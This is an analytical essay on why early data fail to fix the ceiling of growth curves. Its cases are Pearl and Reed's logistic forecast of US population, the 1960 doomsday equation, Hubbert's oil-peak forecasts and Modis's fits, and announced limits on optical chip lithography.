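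The best-known successful forecast is for satellite television. In 1992, two years before the American service DirecTV launched, Bass and colleagues forecast its subscribers from a survey of buying intentions and the spread of earlier products. In a 2001 article they reported that the forecast had been close to the actual numbers over the first five years. They were judging their own work, and five years of subscriptions is a weak test of m, the market potential. In the table above, a forecast that set m at half its true value would still have been within 1% in year 5.

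## Population: why early data do not fix the ceiling of a logistic curve

Early forecasters who estimated ceilings from growth curves are best known for studying the population of the United States, which the government had counted every ten years since 1790. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted a logistic curve to these counts and estimated a ceiling of about 197 million people. The population passed that number less than fifty years later.

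### The American census

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, wanted population figures for the years between censuses, which statisticians needed to calculate birth and death rates. Any smooth curve through the census counts would have provided these. But they also wanted a law of growth, and they accepted that curve fitting alone could not establish one, so they started from a hypothesis. They supposed that a population in a limited area grows in proportion both to its present size and to the number of additional people the area could support. In a thinly settled country, people have large families and urge friends abroad to join them, and both tendencies weaken as the country fills up. Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, reprints much of the argument.

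This hypothesis is the logistic equation. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst had published it some eighty years earlier and given the curve its name, but Pearl and Reed arrived at it independently. In the notation of Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, their result was

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32·e^(−0.0313x))

where y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780. The curve passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, and it is never more than 3.3% away from the ten censuses in between. Its inflection point falls in 1914, four years after the last count that Pearl and Reed used.

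The table compares this curve, and a second one that Pearl and colleagues fitted in 1940, with the counts in Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*. All figures are in millions. (The counts from 1950 onwards include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.)

| Year | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | | 122.8 |
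| 1940 | 136.3 | | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The 1920 forecast was accurate for thirty years. It was within 2% of the count in 1920, 1930 and 1950, and nearly 4% too high in 1940. By 1960 it was 11% too low, and the population passed the predicted ceiling in about 1967. In 2000 the population was one and a half times what the curve predicted.

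The 1940 revision made the forecast worse. After slow growth in the 1930s, the new fit lowered the ceiling to 184 million. It matched the past better, with a typical error of 0.88 million over the sixteen censuses, compared with 1.37 million for the original. But it was 5% too low in 1950, when the original was only 2% too low, and the population passed the revised ceiling in about 1962. Texas A&M gives a logistic fit to the counts up to 2000 with a ceiling of 443 million. To follow the later growth, that curve has to start with 7.8 million people in 1790, about twice the actual population.

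The forecast failed mainly because births rose sharply after the Second World War. The US population grew by 7% in the 1930s, 15% in the 1940s and 18% in the 1950s. The British statistician Udny Yule had pointed out in a 1925 address, which Shulman also reprints, that a population whose percentage growth keeps rising cannot be following a single logistic curve. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the excess over the forecast to immigration. This can be only part of the explanation, because immigrants had been arriving throughout the period that Pearl and Reed fitted, and their hypothesis allowed for them.

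Pearl and Reed had protected themselves against such an outcome. Their forecast held only if no "cataclysmic" change in the conditions of growth occurred, and they promised to fit a new curve if one did. The condition is reasonable, but a planner in 1920 had no way to judge how likely such a change was. They also suggested that a population might grow in successive logistic steps, with a new ceiling taking over before growth reached the old one. That may well be how populations grow, but if so, the ceiling of the present step does not limit later growth.

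### Why technology forecasters adopted the curve

The logistic curve appeals to people who study technology because it has only three parameters, ordinary software can fit it, and it often matches past data impressively well. It also seemed to apply to more than human populations. Pearl and Reed had already noticed that their equation describes certain chemical reactions in which the product speeds up its own formation. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, treats a commercial product as a species that multiplies and its market as a limited niche that the species fills. Modis, a forecaster, reckoned that he had fitted two or three logistic curves a day for 22 years.

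Sandberg and colleagues distinguish fitting a curve to a complete history from fitting it to a history whose future part is missing. A curve can fit every complete history and still fail repeatedly when the later data are missing. The logistic curve also fits past data less often than enthusiasts suggest. Elitzur notes that much of the data on the spread of innovations conflicts with its symmetrical shape.

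### The doomsday equation

Forty years after Pearl and Reed, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to world population and found no ceiling at all. Their paper appeared in Science in 1960 under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they used 24 estimates that covered about two thousand years. They argued that people differ from other species because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the limits on its own growth. Their equation was

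N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people in billions and t is the year. The expression in brackets is the time left until 13 November 2026. As it shrinks to zero, N goes to infinity.

If the exponent is rounded to 1, the equation is equivalent to dN/dt = N²/179. The relative growth rate is then N/179, which rises linearly with N, whereas on a logistic curve it falls linearly. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Unlike an exponential curve, the model reaches infinity at a finite date, though news reports often call it exponential, as UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) does.

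Nobody could have expected the equation to hold to the end, and some readers took the paper as a joke about the alarm over population. Yet in the 1970s and 1980s the equation was closer to the actual numbers than many demographers' projections. World population did not fall below the equation's curve until about 1993.

The growth rate had diverged from the curve much earlier. The equation predicted that it would rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.9% in 1993, but it peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited by UA.News. The peak rate, a little over 2%, was higher than the equation required at the time, which kept the total close to the curve for another thirty years. *Global population*, which plots the relative growth rate against the number of people, finds that the pattern changed in about 1970. Someone who checked only the total would have thought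 the equation was sound for about twenty years after that.

Population growth slowed for social reasons. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, explains that better medicine, hygiene and food supply had driven the earlier growth by keeping more children alive. Once more children survived, parents had fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

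Pearl and Reed chose a formula with a built-in ceiling, while von Foerster's group chose one that grows without limit. Both formulas fitted the available data well, but each long-run forecast came largely from the choice of formula.

### What noise does to the estimate

While the level y is small, the relative growth rate of a logistic curve, k(1 − y/L), hardly depends on the ceiling L. Suppose k is 0.40 a year and y is 5. The relative growth rate is then 0.380 with a ceiling of 100 and 0.398 with a ceiling of 1,000, so a forecaster has to detect a gap of 0.018 to tell these ceilings apart. If each measurement of the level has a typical error of 5%, a growth rate calculated from two successive measurements has a typical error of about 0.07, four times the gap.

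The forecaster doesn't know k either, and a ceiling of 1,000 with a k of 0.382 also gives a relative growth rate of 0.380. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, which means that the available data can't determine a parameter of the model. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis of a similar growth model in which early data were informative about k but almost useless for estimating L. Data from after the inflection point were informative about L but not k.

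Verhulst used the American census counts from 1790 to 1840 as his example of growth without limits, because the population had multiplied by about 2.1 in every period of 25 years. On Pearl and Reed's later curve, the multiple should have fallen from 2.14 for 1790–1815 to 2.08 for 1815–1840. In Verhulst's figures, the multiple changed by about that much from one five-year step to the next, so he could not have detected the slowdown.

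Pearl and Reed's own method makes the effect easy to calculate. If a, b and c are three counts at equal intervals, the logistic curve through them has the ceiling

L = b(ab + bc − 2ac) / (b² − ac)

When growth is exponential, b² equals ac and the denominator is zero. Early growth is nearly exponential, so the denominator is close to zero and a small error in one count changes L enormously. The table gives the ceilings, in millions, that a forecaster would have calculated at three dates, first from the recorded counts and then with the middle count 1% higher or lower.

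| Counts used | Ceiling | Middle count 1% higher | Middle count 1% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790, 1820, 1850 | 431 | 219 | no ceiling |
| 1790, 1830, 1870 | 223 | 186 | 282 |
| 1790, 1850, 1910 | 197 | 191 | 205 |

An error of 1% is small for a census. Pearl and colleagues thought the counts might be wrong by about as much as their forecast for 1940, which missed by nearly 4%. They put the 1870 population at 38.6 million, while Texas A&M lists 39.8 million. Using the higher figure raises the ceiling in the second row from 223 million to 354 million. A fit to all the censuses would depend less on any single count, but the data would still contain little information about L until growth had slowed substantially.

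By 1910 the calculation was fairly stable. Even a 3% error in the 1850 count would have left the ceiling between 179 and 223 million, so errors in the counts can't explain why the population reached 281 million. The forecast failed because it relied on growth continuing to follow one logistic curve.

### When perfect data are not enough

If a process is logistic, three exact measurements are enough to find its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues show that three are not enough if the process might follow a different S-curve. They write the growth of a quantity y as dy/dt = k·H(y)·y, where H is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling, L. For a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L. In their simplest alternative, H stays at 1 until y reaches half of L, then falls.

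On such a curve, growth is purely exponential up to half the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues draw it for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and the four curves coincide until the lowest one nears its limit. Below half the lowest ceiling, a forecaster could not tell them apart even with an infinite number of error-free measurements. Fitting a logistic curve to those measurements would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but its precision would come from the assumed formula rather than the data.

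The example is artificial, but something similar happens whenever early and late growth depend on different people, as they did with computers and mobile phones. Sandberg and colleagues also simulate two epidemics, each in a population split into a small group (10%) and a large group (90%). In one, 80% of the large group is immune, while in the other, people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. The case numbers are the same for 18 days and then diverge widely.

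They test the logistic curve itself with a simulation. The true curve has k = 1, a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. They take five measurements, at times −5 to −1, and add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. At the first three of those times, the true level is below 0.05 and so smaller than a typical error. They assume beforehand that the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, then estimate it from the measurements. They repeat this procedure 500 times.

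When k was unknown, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When the researchers supplied the true k, it averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. They conclude that knowledge of the underlying process helps, since the second average is much closer to 1.

This is weaker support than it looks. The average of all ceilings between 0 and 2 is 1, so a method that made no use of the measurements would also have been right on average. If the standard deviations describe how the estimates varied between repeats, the typical error of a single estimate was about 0.18 without k and 0.19 with it. Knowing k removed the bias towards a low ceiling, but it would not have made a forecaster with only one history more accurate.

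### Estimates that follow the present

Early fits also usually put the ceiling too low. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve as new cases arrived. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one came. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so these fits put the ceiling at about twice the current level. The researchers point out that this is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing else about the ceiling.

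Pearl and Reed's result looks much the same, since their ceiling was 2.1 times the 1910 population. Their estimate may not have been biased, because American growth really had been slowing. But a forecaster should be suspicious of a fit that places the turning point almost exactly at the end of the data.

Forecasters made the same error with Covid-19. Sandberg and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 that used a logistic model to forecast a final total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, when they wrote, the number was at least ten times as high. Logistic curves had fitted the Chinese outbreaks well once those were over. Lockdowns imposed in response to forecasts would not explain the underestimate, because they reduce infections and so would have made the forecasts too high.

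Sandberg and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to treat a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound if damping grows at least in proportion to the quantity. If damping grows quickly as soon as the quantity rises above zero, they would read the estimate as an upper bound instead.

That exception seems backwards for someone who fits a logistic curve. Suppose the true ceiling is 100 and the relative growth rate drops below k in proportion to the square root of the level, so growth slows strongly from the start. The rate is 10% below k at a level of 1 and 30% below it at a level of 9. A logistic curve assumes that the rate falls in a straight line, and a line through those two points reaches zero at 37. This estimate is far too low, so it is still a lower bound. Now suppose the drop is proportional to the square of the level, so most of the slowing comes late. A line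 through the same two levels reaches zero at about 1,000, ten times the true ceiling. The advice is therefore least safe when there is a hard limit ahead that has hardly begun to slow growth.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

Modis and Alain Debecker tried to measure how quickly the estimate improves. In a study first published in 1994, they fitted logistic curves to tens of thousands of simulated series with random errors and drew up tables of the error to expect. For example, Modis reports that if the data cover about half of the fitted curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the ceiling will be within 20% of the estimate with 95% confidence. He warns that forecasters often quote error margins at a confidence level of only 68%, so nearly a third of the true values will lie outside them.

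A margin of 20% is useful, so some ceilings estimated before the midpoint deserve some trust. But to apply that margin, the forecaster has to know how much of the curve the data cover, which depends on the unknown ceiling. By their own fit, Pearl and Reed had seen 47% of the curve. A 20% margin around their ceiling would have run from 158 to 237 million, and the population passed the top of that range in the mid-1980s. It reached 281 million in 2000, so the 92 million of 1910 were at most a third of any true ceiling. A rule of thumb from the Covid-19 literature, that forecasts become reliable once the level passes a third of L, is circular in the same way.

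Modis also reports that all fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings. The fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and larger errors in the data allow it to flatten earlier and lower. His remedy is to make several fits with different weights on the data points and keep the one with the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points the most weight. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He called this bad luck, since 18% was within the 95% margin for his data. That may be right, but an error so close to the edge of the margin could also mean that the margin was too narrow.

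In a section of Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, Modis writes that the choice of series also matters. Many people fitted S-curves to the total number of Covid-19 infections, but he thinks the daily number was the right series for the United States. From March to July 2020, it rose in two S-shaped steps, each followed by a plateau. He interprets the plateaus as the number of daily infections that Americans were willing to tolerate. Nobody could realistically have calculated such a ceiling in advance.

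The best way to estimate the ceiling is to use evidence from outside the series. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and in the simplest theory, if each patient would infect three others in a population without immunity, the epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of people have had it. That evidence can be poor too, because early in an epidemic nobody knows how many others each patient would infect. Geologists who forecast American oil production had better evidence, since they could estimate separately how much oil could be extracted.

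## United States oil: a forecast with an independently estimated ceiling

### Hubbert's method

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. Production was still rising then, and it did peak in 1970. Hubbert based his ceiling on geologists' estimates of how much oil the country could eventually recover, whereas Pearl and Reed had calculated theirs from the same census counts they were extending.

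Hubbert's *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) reported that American oil production had doubled every 8.7 years from 1880 to 1930. Half of all the oil the country had produced by 1956 came from the previous 16 years. No finite resource could sustain such growth for long, but this did not show when the growth would end.

Hubbert estimated the date of the peak from a chart of annual production. The curve has to start at zero and return to zero when the oil is gone, and the area under it is the total amount produced. Each rectangle on the chart's grid represented 25 billion barrels, so an estimated total of 150 billion allowed six rectangles. By the end of 1955 the country had produced 52.5 billion barrels, which filled about two. Production was still rising, so the peak was still to come. But old oilfields decline slowly, and their decline would take up much of the remaining area.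 Hubbert's curve peaked in about 1965. When he raised the total to 200 billion barrels, the peak moved to about 1970.

The date of the peak depends on the shape of the production curve as well as the area under it. Hubbert assumed that production would fall about as fast as it had risen. His forecast for coal shows how much the assumed shape can matter. He calculated that world coal supplies would last about 1,250 years if production stayed level, but that production would peak in about 2150 if it rose to three times the rate at the time. He had less choice of shape for American oil because a third of his estimated total had already been extracted.

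Hubbert later replaced the hand-drawn curve with a formula in which cumulative production, Q, follows a logistic curve. Annual production, P, is then

P = k·Q·(1 − Q/L)

where L is the total recoverable oil. Production peaks when half the oil is gone, at kL/4 barrels a year. If geologists supply L, one year's values of P and Q are enough to calculate k and the peak date. The table does this with Hubbert's figures for 1955, when production was 2.42 billion barrels.

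Two other estimates were larger. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) reports that the US Department of the Interior considered 300 billion barrels reasonable in 1956. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* quotes a 1962 letter in which Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey called 590 billion barrels conservative.

| Total recoverable oil, billion barrels | Peak year | Peak production, billion barrels a year |
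|---|---|---|
| 150 (Hubbert) | 1964 | 2.7 |
| 200 (Hubbert's higher figure) | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 300 (Department of the Interior) | 1983 | 4.2 |
| 590 (cited by McKelvey) | 2002 | 7.5 |

The first two dates are close to the ones Hubbert read off his chart. Estimating L independently avoids the identifiability problem, but the forecast's accuracy then depends on the geologists' estimates, which differed by a factor of four.

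### Where the two totals came from

Hubbert started with an estimate by L. G. Weeks, of Standard Oil of New Jersey, that the country's land area would yield 110 billion barrels. He raised it to 130 billion because production methods had improved since about 1948, then added 20 billion for offshore fields. As a check, he took another geologist's estimate of 170 billion barrels for all petroleum liquids and calculated that about 144 billion of this would be crude oil.

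Hubbert had much less evidence for the 200 billion figure. He supposed that his estimate might be 50 billion barrels too low, an amount equal to eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field. His best estimate gave a peak five years too early, and the forecast that got the year right relied on this allowance for error.

Both totals covered only oil that companies could extract with existing techniques, which was about a third of the oil underground. Hubbert expected techniques to improve, but too slowly over the next 10 or 15 years to change the peak date much. He thought later improvements would mainly slow the decline.

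Hubbert already had evidence that estimates of total oil tend to rise. Weeks's estimate for American land had to be raised by 20 billion barrels after only eight years. Weeks had also estimated a total of 155 billion barrels for the Middle East, but by 1956 companies had already proved that more than that existed. Hubbert raised the figure to 375 billion and called it a rough order of magnitude.

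Hubbert later stopped estimating the ceiling independently. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model*, in a 1962 monograph he fitted the logistic formula to production from 1911 to 1961 and calculated the ceiling from the fit. He no longer had to choose between geologists' estimates, but his method now had the same weakness as Pearl and Reed's.

### The peak, the decline and the new record

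The table gives official figures from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Those up to 2008 are from *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2010*, the 2018 figure is from *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019), and the 2025 figure is from *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026).

| Year | US crude oil production, million barrels a day |
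|---|---|
| 1955 | 6.8 |
| 1970 | 9.6 |
| 1976 | 8.1 |
| 1985 | 9.0 |
| 2008 | 5.0 |
| 2018 | 11.0 |
| 2025 | 13.7 |

Hubbert predicted the date of peak production very well but underestimated its height. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, his higher curve reached about 3 billion barrels a year, while actual production in 1970 was 3.5 billion.

US production rose again between 1976 and 1985 as Alaska's output grew from 0.2 to 1.8 million barrels a day. Alaska was not yet a state in 1956, and Hubbert's list of offshore areas covered only Texas, Louisiana and California, so it seems fair to leave Alaska out when judging his forecast. Without Alaska and Hawaii, production fell from 9.4 million barrels a day in 1970 to 7.1 million in 1985 and 4.3 million in 2008.

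Even so, production fell more slowly than he expected. A symmetrical curve with a total of 200 billion barrels and a peak of 3 billion a year in 1970 drops to about 1 billion a year by 2008. Actual production that year was 1.8 billion barrels, or 1.6 billion without Alaska.

After 2008, companies began producing large amounts of oil from shale and other rock so dense that oil hardly flows through it. They drilled horizontally through the rock and fractured it with high-pressure fluid (fracking). Production passed the 1970 record in 2018 and set another record in 2025.

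According to Deming, the United States had produced 239 billion barrels of oil by the end of 2021. He calls Hubbert's figure of 200 billion an absolute upper limit, which is too strong for the 1956 paper, where it was a trial figure. But Deming reports that Hubbert still expected the total to stay below 200 billion in 1967, and by then it was his ceiling.

A better estimate of all recoverable oil would have given a less accurate peak date. With a ceiling of 300 billion barrels, which now looks much closer to the truth than 200 billion, the logistic formula puts the peak in 1983. Resilience's *A summary of Adam Brandt's "Review of Mathematical Models"* notes that several studies in the 1950s came close to the peak date, and that all of them set the total too low. Their totals were reasonable for the techniques that companies would use over the next few decades, and those techniques determined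 when production first peaked.

Hubbert forecast that American natural gas production would peak around 1970 at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year. He based this on an independent estimate that cumulative production would eventually total 850 trillion cubic feet. In 2025 the country produced 39 trillion cubic feet, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

### Forecasts of a world peak

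For the whole world, Hubbert took the total recoverable oil to be 1,250 billion barrels. He assumed that production would rise to two and a half times its 1956 rate, which put the peak in about 2000. This total constrained the world curve much less than the American total constrained the American curve, because the world had used only about 7% of its recoverable oil and gas.

The American peak in 1970 made such forecasts much more credible. President Jimmy Carter said in 1977 that world production could probably rise for another six or eight years. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted a peak shortly after 2000, followed by an irreversible decline. Deming puts world production at 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and 34 billion in 2018, an increase of 57%.

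Sandberg and colleagues plotted forecasts of the world oil peak by the year each was made. Forecasters had repeatedly said the peak was near while production kept rising. They had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect an eventual peak, since oil is finite, but they could not work out from these how much oil people would be able to extract or how much they would want.

Some of Hubbert's opponents made mistakes too. Deming praises the geologist A. I. Levorsen, who told a United Nations conference in 1949 that the world had enough oil for several hundred years. Levorsen estimated that 1,500 billion barrels remained undiscovered, which would last 44 years at the 2018 rate of production. His conclusion could hold only if demand hardly grew, the same assumption that led Hartree to expect Britain to need three computers.

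### Whether oil production follows a bell curve

The forecast of the American peak was a single success, so it could not show how well the method works elsewhere. Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*, collected production histories for 139 regions, from American states to continents. He compared Hubbert's bell curve with five alternatives, some of which rose and fell in straight lines or at constant percentage rates. Three of the six curves could rise and fall at different rates. He also checked whether production was symmetrical and whether larger regions had smoother curves.

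Brandt fitted the curves to histories that were already known, so, as he stressed, he was not testing whether the method could predict. He also excluded regions whose production had not risen and fallen in a single cycle. That is reasonable when comparing six single-peaked curves, but it removes the cases that matter most to a forecaster, who can't know whether a second cycle is coming. Brandt's data ended in 2004, when American production still seemed to be in permanent decline.

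Before Brandt's work, supporters and critics of the method disagreed about what the record looked like. Campbell had published dozens of national production curves, but he relied on private data and often did not separate past production from his own projections. The economist Michael Lynch found that only 8 of 51 countries outside the OPEC cartel had curves that looked bell-shaped.

The bell curve also has little theoretical basis. Laherrère justified it with the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a bell-shaped distribution. He argued that more than 20,000 American producers were acting at random. Brandt replied that producers are not independent, because they respond to the same influences, such as transport costs, nearby markets, regulation and national politics. From 1957 to 1968, for example, Texas regulators kept more than half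 of the state's production capacity idle.

A bell-shaped production curve does not prove that a resource is running out. Deming cites Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal whose production closely followed a symmetrical Hubbert curve. Production fell because customers wanted less of it, and much of the coal is still in the ground.

Hubbert drew a single peak for the whole country, although his 1956 paper described two production cycles in Illinois. Prospectors there used surface geology to find oil from about 1905, and production then declined for decades. In 1937 companies began searching with the seismograph, which locates buried rock layers from reflected shock waves. Production reached a second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois because nobody had yet explored the deeper rocks.

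Ohio was his example of a simple rise and fall, with a peak in about 1896. In 2019 Ohio produced more oil than it had at that peak.

The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) describes later models that add several cycles together, each for a different technique or type of rock. These models can fit histories like that of Illinois, but using one for a long forecast requires predicting cycles that have not started.

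### A forecast for part of the oil

One defense of the logistic curve excludes the oil that departed from it. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) separates fracked oil from oil produced by "standard" methods, using American production data up to early 2018. He compares fracking to a mutation that creates a new species, which then follows its own growth curve. Cumulative standard production fits a logistic curve very well. Modis estimates that it had reached 85% of its ceiling, and gives the ceiling an uncertainty of ±2.8% at 95% confidence.

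Production since then has not supported this precision. His standard curve falls from 1.08 billion barrels in 2020 to 0.86 billion in 2025, which implies about 0.94 billion in 2023. According to EIA's *How much shale (tight) oil is produced in the United States?*, dense rock supplied 64% of American crude that year, a category that roughly matches Modis's fracked oil. All other sources produced about 1.7 billion barrels, 80% more than his curve implies.

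The forecast looks good again under a still narrower definition of oil production. EIA's *Tight oil production in Permian drives growth in onshore U.S. Lower 48* (2025) separately reports older kinds of onshore production outside Alaska and Hawaii. This production averaged 2.1 million barrels a day in 2024, or about 0.77 billion barrels for the year. Modis's curve implies about 0.90 billion, which is only 17% too high. But this comparison also leaves out offshore and Alaskan oil, which he had included.

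Modis's separate curve for fracked oil was only 30% complete and had a much wider margin of 30% on its ceiling. It placed the midpoint in February 2021, less than three years after his data ended, and predicted that production would fall to 2.0 billion barrels by 2025. Production from dense rock was about 3.3 billion barrels in 2024. Modis forecast 2.9 billion barrels for all American crude in 2025, but actual production was 5.0 billion.

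The dispute is partly about which quantity matters. Brandt observed that Campbell and other followers of Hubbert were forecasting conventional oil, while economists cared mainly about the switch to substitutes. The two groups often argued as though their estimates were comparable. A forecast of conventional oil suits someone who makes equipment for ordinary onshore wells, but anyone planning a refinery or a national energy policy needs to know about all the oil, so a forecast that leaves out fracking is no longer enough for them.

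It also matters whether the forecaster chose the definition before or after production departed from the curve. Hubbert said in 1956 that his totals assumed existing techniques, so his defenders didn't add that condition later. But he drew his curves for all American crude production until it ran out, and he expected new techniques only to make the decline less steep. Modis separated fracked oil after it had already moved total production away from the curve. If every departure can be attributed to a new kind of oil, no production figure can contradict the theory.

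### The ceiling of a method and the ceiling of a service

A method is one way of doing a job, such as pumping oil from rock through which it flows easily. The service is what people want from it, in this case liquid fuel. A method can reach its ceiling while the service continues to grow, because another method takes over. Hubbert understood this. He wrote that a decline in crude oil need not leave the country short of liquid fuel, since it could make fuel from coal and from oil shale, a rock that has to be heated to release its oil. (Most of today's "shale oil" is ordinary oil trapped in dense rock.)

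The ceiling of a single method is therefore only a lower bound on what the service can reach, but it can still matter for a long time. American production fell for most of the 38 years after 1970, and a planner counting on a new technique in 1975 would have waited more than three decades for it. Meanwhile, drivers got their fuel from abroad. Imports had risen from 3.2 to 6.2 million barrels a day by 1973, which left the country exposed when Arab producers stopped their shipments that October.

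Price also affects how much oil a method can yield. Oil executives surveyed in March 2026 said new wells in the two main parts of the Permian Basin, the largest American shale region, needed an average of $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs. When the pandemic pushed prices below $50 in 2020, production from dense rock fell sharply. A geologist's estimate of recoverable oil is therefore incomplete without the price and techniques it is based on, and a forecaster who uses it as a ceiling has to judge how long both will stay the same. Engineers who announced physical limits for computer chips also had to judge how long techniques would stay the same, and techniques changed much faster in their industry.

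## Computer chips: physical limits announced and passed

Chip makers print circuits with light, and since the 1970s engineers have repeatedly calculated how fine that printing could become. They used a sound formula but assumed lenses and materials that other engineers soon improved. The industry did reach a lasting limit on processor clock speeds, which almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s for a reason that engineers had published thirty years earlier.

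### How light prints a circuit

In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the circuit. A lens projects the pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating called resist. A chemical developer washes away the resist that the light reached, and the manufacturer etches or adds material where the surface is bare. A chip needs many layers, each lined up precisely with the one beneath.

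Light spreads out after it passes through a narrow gap, and this blurs fine patterns. Engineers estimate the smallest feature a machine can print with the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's lithography machines, explains the terms in *CD = k1 • λ / NA*. The symbol λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens can collect. Fine patterns scatter light at wide angles, so a lens that collects more of it reproduces finer detail. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, including the resist and the way light strikes the mask.

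ASML gives the physical minimum of k₁ as 0.25. This limit follows from work on microscopes by the German physicist Ernst Abbe in the 1870s. If lines and gaps are equally wide, no lens can separate lines narrower than λ/(4·NA).

The table applies the formula to three generations of machines. A nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre.

| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature |
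|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCA stepper, 1978 | 436 nm | 0.28 | 0.8 | 1,250 nm |
| Immersion scanner | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.25 | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet scanner | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.3 | 12 nm |

A stepper exposes the wafer one small area at a time, and the American company GCA was the first to sell one. ZEISS's *History of lithography optics* lists the resolution of that stepper's lens as 1,000 nm, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.64 instead of 0.8.

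In an immersion scanner, water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer, which raises the maximum aperture from 1, the limit in air, to about 1.44. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have to use mirrors because glass absorbs their light. They have a much smaller aperture, but the wavelength of their light is 14 times shorter.

### The limit announced in 1977

In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994, published in a journal in 1995), Henderson investigated why experts kept announcing the end of optical lithography. She interviewed more than a hundred people and collected cost and sales data for every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986.

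When experts first announced a limit with confidence, in 1977, they assumed a numerical aperture of 0.167 and a k₁ of 1. With the 436 nm light then in use, the smallest feature came out at 2,600 nm. They doubted that wavelengths below about 240 nm would be practical, so they put the final limit at about 1,400 nm. Beyond that, they expected chip makers to switch to X-rays or beams of electrons, which have far shorter wavelengths. (Henderson calls the 240 nm light the "i-line", but Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *i-line reduction-projection exposure system* gives the i-line as 365 nm. The same assumptions would then give 2,200 nm.)

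The aperture of 0.167 looks like a property of lenses, but it also reflected what chip makers asked for. An image is sharp only within a certain distance above and below the wafer's surface, which engineers call the depth of focus:

depth of focus = k₂ × λ / NA²

Here k₂ is about 0.5. Doubling the aperture halves the smallest feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. In the early 1980s, chip makers wanted a depth of focus about three times the smallest feature. Dividing the second formula by the first gives this ratio as k₂/(k₁ × NA). If k₁ is 1, the ratio equals 3 when the aperture is 0.5/3, or 0.167. The wavelength cancels out, so switching to shorter wavelengths would not have allowed a larger aperture.

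The leading machines of the late 1970s also focused light with mirrors, and their designers found it very hard to raise the aperture above 0.167. But the lens ZEISS made for GCA's stepper in 1977 had an aperture of 0.28 and, by the company's own figure, could already print finer features than the supposed limit. Experts had some excuse for overlooking it, because until about 1980 nobody knew whether chip makers would widely adopt steppers.

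Lenses then improved much faster than people had expected of a mature science, especially after Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s. Chip makers got better at keeping wafers in focus and accepted a depth of focus about equal to the smallest feature, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

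The smallest feature shrank by a factor of 73, from 2,600 nm under the 1977 assumptions to 36 nm with the immersion scanner. The larger aperture contributed a factor of 8, the lower k₁ a factor of 4 and the shorter wavelength only 2.3. The experts had expected nearly all further progress to come from shorter wavelengths.

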